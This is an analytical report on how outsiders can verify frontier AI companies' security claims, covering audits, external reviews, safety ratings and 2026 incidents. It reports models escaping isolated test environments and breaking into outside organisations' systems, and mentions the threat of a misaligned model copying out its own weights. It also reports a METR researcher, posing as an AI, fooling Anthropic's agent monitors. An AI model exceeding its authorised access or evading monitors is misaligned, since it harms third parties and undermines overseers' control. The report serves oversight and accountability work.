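An audit can confirm more when the auditor has wider access and relies less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one AI system and relies heavily on formal statements by company staff. An AAL-2 audit takes at least several months. The auditor reads internal documents, interviews staff in several departments, and draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. An AAL-3 audit lasts several years, and the auditor may examine any system, process or decision. AAL-4 is continuous and should reach the right conclusion even if the company is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty.

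In the earlier example, a company writes "third-party experts regularly test our systems", but its testers attacked only the servers that handle customers' requests and never the cluster that holds the weights. The table applies each level's access rules to that claim. The last column is a judgement about how those rules would work in practice.

| Level | Evidence about security testing | Would the auditor find the gap? |
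|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Written statements from staff, an organisation chart, a few documents about the audited system | Probably not, because the weight cluster is likely to be outside the audit |
| AAL-2 | Security documents, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews with security staff | Probably, if the auditor reads the testers' report and compares its targets with a list of the company's systems |
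| AAL-3 | Anything the auditor asks for, including every test report, plus direct checks of the security controls | Almost certainly, and also whether the company had shown only its best results |
| AAL-4 | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Yes, even if the company had forged the testers' report |

According to Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-2 audit can reveal basic failures of security controls and gaps between policy and practice, but only in the areas the auditor samples. They warn in particular about companies that protect a public product well but leave training servers and weight storage comparatively exposed. An auditor who looked only at the product could write an accurate, favourable report without examining the systems that matter more to a thief.

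In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the best current practice, recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and described the two higher levels as not yet feasible. It roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. The leading developers can afford this, since a $1 million audit would cost little more than 1% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Independence may be harder to arrange, because AAL-3 requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Illinois's audits would not meet that condition.

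Companies may also be reluctant to let outsiders read a list of their weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and note that companies already share sensitive information with penetration testers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion. A company that merely publishes nothing should be judged less harshly, because a public test report is much more likely to help attackers than one whose only outside reader is an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

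### External review at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review, which the company calls an experiment. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must send the risk report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to its board, and can remove from it only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information to judge the risks, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may criticise the company publicly, including for how it handled the review, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

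These are good terms, but Anthropic largely controls when they apply, since it decides whether its models have passed the threshold that can make a full review compulsory. METR reviewed that question for the August 2026 report. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Under version 3.0, an outsider's opinion on whether the threshold has been crossed doesn't trigger a full review.

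The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review whatever the company itself concludes. It didn't request one for the August report, and thezvi wrote that it should at minimum do so next time. This power could matter for security claims because the trust could ask for a reviewer who knows how to attack networks.

Even a full review would start from Anthropic's risk report, not its testers' reports. A reviewer who received an appendix like February's, which mentioned no outside tests, would have to ask for any results, and Anthropic says only that it expects to spend some time on follow-up questions. If Anthropic declined to provide the results, the reviewer could at least state publicly that the report lacked the information needed to judge the company's security.

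### What METR has and hasn't examined

None of METR's published reviews of Anthropic is about the security of model weights, and no other outside reviewer appears to have published one on that subject. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Its May review of the February risk report covered the section on automated research, while weight security was in an appendix. Its two November publications drew on extensive non-public data, but both were about AI's role in speeding up research.

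The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues came closest to checking the security claims. It covered the part of the August report on misaligned models. Such a model might try to copy its own weights to a computer outside the company, so Anthropic lists weight security among the measures that could block it. Thezvi was unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and pointed out that its weight security was still at the ASL-3 level. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the company's account of its controls made sense, but they couldn't compare it with a penetration tester's findings.

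METR has shown that a more thorough check is possible. METR (2026) reports that its researcher inside Anthropic, playing the part of an AI model, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's AI agents "with modest effort", although monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Anthropic has therefore already let an outsider attack one of its internal systems and publish an embarrassing result, and it could let a firm try to reach its model weights on similar terms.

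METR's review of Anthropic's risk report supports some of the company's conclusions about its models. Readers could easily mistake it for support for the claim that world-class penetration testers regularly probe Anthropic's infrastructure, but METR hasn't yet reported seeing those testers' work.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

A company can't prevent a rating by refusing access. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Staff gathered public documents and benchmark results up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five returned. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded the companies in each area from A+ to F, and the index averaged their grades on a scale up to 4.3.

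| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, scored between 0.88 and 0.33. The index doesn't rate Microsoft or Amazon.

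None of the 37 indicators specifically measures how well a company protects its own infrastructure. One covers bug bounties for "system vulnerabilities", and the index praises Meta because its bounties extend to catastrophic risks. The indicator on risk treatment, meaning the measures a framework sets out to reduce risk, could cover some security promises. The survey had 34 questions about whistleblowing, safety testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams, but no section on information security. The panel was distinguished, but its members' published biographies don't mention experience of breaking into or defending networks.

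The index therefore contains no finding about whether outsiders test the systems that hold model weights. The closest it comes is a criticism that companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". Anthropic's C+ and xAI's F are not security grades and do not show how easy either company's weights would be to steal. The index's evidence also ended seven weeks before the first of the July incidents became public, so those incidents did not affect the grades.

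### Scores for written promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found anywhere among its competitors would have scored 51%, so unrealistic standards can't fully explain the low scores.

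The paper classes security against theft under containment measures, one part of risk treatment. The median score for risk treatment as a whole was 21%, and a company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%. The paper attributes many low scores to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its word. Google's optional red-teaming and Microsoft's use of third parties "where appropriate" have the same weakness.

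The scores measure disclosure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what a company does, and that they checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could therefore raise its score by promising annual test attacks by an outside team before any had taken place. Hiring excellent testers would not raise a company's score unless it disclosed the work.

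Some grades in the Future of Life Institute's index reflect companies' behaviour, because the institute uses benchmark results and tries to assess the tests companies have run on their models rather than those they promise. But it has no equivalent evidence about attacks on a company's network, so on that subject it too can record only what companies choose to say.

Ratings are better at showing that a company has dropped a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and argued that without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Anthropic's 34% score dates from before February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the expectation of independent testing by expert red-teamers. A new score using the same criteria would help show how much the change affected the company's written commitments,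 but not its actual testing.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Containing models is a different task from keeping thieves out, but both depend on somebody noticing unusual activity and acting on it. According to a letter from Casar (2026), OpenAI's report acknowledges that an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that the significance of this was not escalated.

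This bears on OpenAI's infrastructure and is uncomfortable for the company, which said in 2025 that SpecterOps' simulated attacks had helped it detect intruders. It doesn't show that the claim was false. SpecterOps may have improved detection in the corporate network without ever testing this environment, which would fit OpenAI's original list, since that left out research systems. The team also did notice something in this case, and the failure came afterwards.

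OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation partner. They had been instructed to attack a fictional target and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between the two companies.

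Anthropic stated that these evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. If so, its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, and they are not evidence that a thief could reach its model weights. This account is plausible because the open connection was in a partner's environment, but it comes from Anthropic itself. The company planned an independent review by METR, which would be more useful for judging Anthropic's security claims if METR checked that the infrastructure was separate as well as how the models behaved.

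The incidents show a limit of claims such as "we test our infrastructure", since a company could test every machine it owns without checking any of its contractors' machines. Anthropic concluded that evaluation environments, including its vendors', need the same security standard as any other system that runs its models, and it promised more rigorous checks on those vendors. Future claims about testing could state whether they cover vendors.

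The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Preparing for outside review therefore exposed the gap before the reviewers had written anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using automated filters to select 9.2 million for its model Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

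The April 2026 incident, in which contractors obtained an API key, is closer to the subject of the security claims because people without permission got past Anthropic's own controls on who could use its models. But using a model through a stolen key is different from copying its weights, which Anthropic said nobody had done.

| Incident | What failed | Relevance to the protection of weights |
|---|---|---|
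| OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face | An isolated test environment, and the escalation of an early warning | Moderate; thieves would exploit slow reactions too |
| Anthropic's models reached outside organisations | A partner's test environment | Small, if Anthropic's account of the separation is right |
| Contractors obtained an Anthropic API key | Anthropic's control over access to its models | Moderate; it allowed unauthorised use, but no copying |
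| Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in a UK AISI test | An exercise run by the institute, which had given the model internet access | None |

Anthropic mentioned the last of these in its August post on security to distinguish it from the others.

Routine monitoring didn't uncover any of the Anthropic cases. An outside tip revealed the API key, a competitor's disclosure led to the discovery of three break-ins, and preparation for METR led to the fourth. According to thezvi, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, citing the recent incidents.

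An incident can disprove a claim about results, such as xAI's 2025 statement that its security was sufficient, but it can rarely disprove a claim about activity. A company that truthfully writes "we conduct regular penetration testing" can still suffer a serious breach.

### Questions from Congress

A group of members of Congress led by Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August, and the company replied on 24 August. Casar called the reply insufficient in a follow-up letter on 2 September, saying that Anthropic had withheld the logs the members asked for and had not fully answered most of their questions.

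Answers to several of the questions would have provided evidence about security testing. One question was whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that such an incident could happen. A complete answer would have to mention any tester who had reported the open connection. Others were whether Anthropic or Irregular had kept network logs of the test environments, who was responsible for reading them, and how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. The last question concerns Anthropic's own systems, so it is more relevant to the company's claims than most of what it disclosed about the break-ins.

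Casar also argued that as long as Anthropic kept the logs to itself, nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. This is a fair point, although Anthropic had a reason to be careful. It had said in July that releasing more than one transcript at that stage could harm the organisations its models had broken into. Giving the logs to METR would largely address both concerns.

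The follow-up letter set a deadline of 15 September, but only a committee subpoena could compel a reply. Casar had asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, and a week later the company disclosed the fourth.

### Why a clean record proves little

No developer discussed here has confirmed a theft of the weights of one of its closed models. This offers limited reassurance, because such thefts may be easy to miss. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and has every reason to keep quiet. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed that Anthropic's models had been in their systems. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier AI companies that have had research secrets stolen, and think there are probably many similar cases that nobody has made public. A company that discovers a theft may also have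 no duty to announce it, as California's narrow reporting rule illustrates.

A clean record should change a reader's estimate of a company's security only slightly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in one year thieves copy the weights of 20 out of 100 companies with weak security and 2 out of 100 with strong security. If every theft became public, 80 of the companies with weak security and 98 of those with strong security would have clean records. A reader who had thought a company was 50% likely to have strong security would raise that estimate to about 55% on seeing its clean record. If only one theft in five became public, 96 of the weak group and more than 99 of the strong group would have clean records, and the estimate would rise only to about 51%. At that disclosure rate, five clean years in a row would raise it to about 55%.

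A known theft would be far more informative. In the same example, weak companies suffer ten times as many thefts, so a theft would lower the estimate from 50% to about 9%. A company's incident record can therefore badly damage its claim but can't give it much support.

A company's clean record would mean more if the company also published how often its defenders catch simulated thefts. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and its staff have noticed nothing. If they catch half of all thefts, there is still an 11% chance that the weights were stolen. If they catch nine out of ten, the chance is about 2%. Security red-team exercises are the usual way to estimate the detection rate, but none of the developers has published that rate for theft of its weights.
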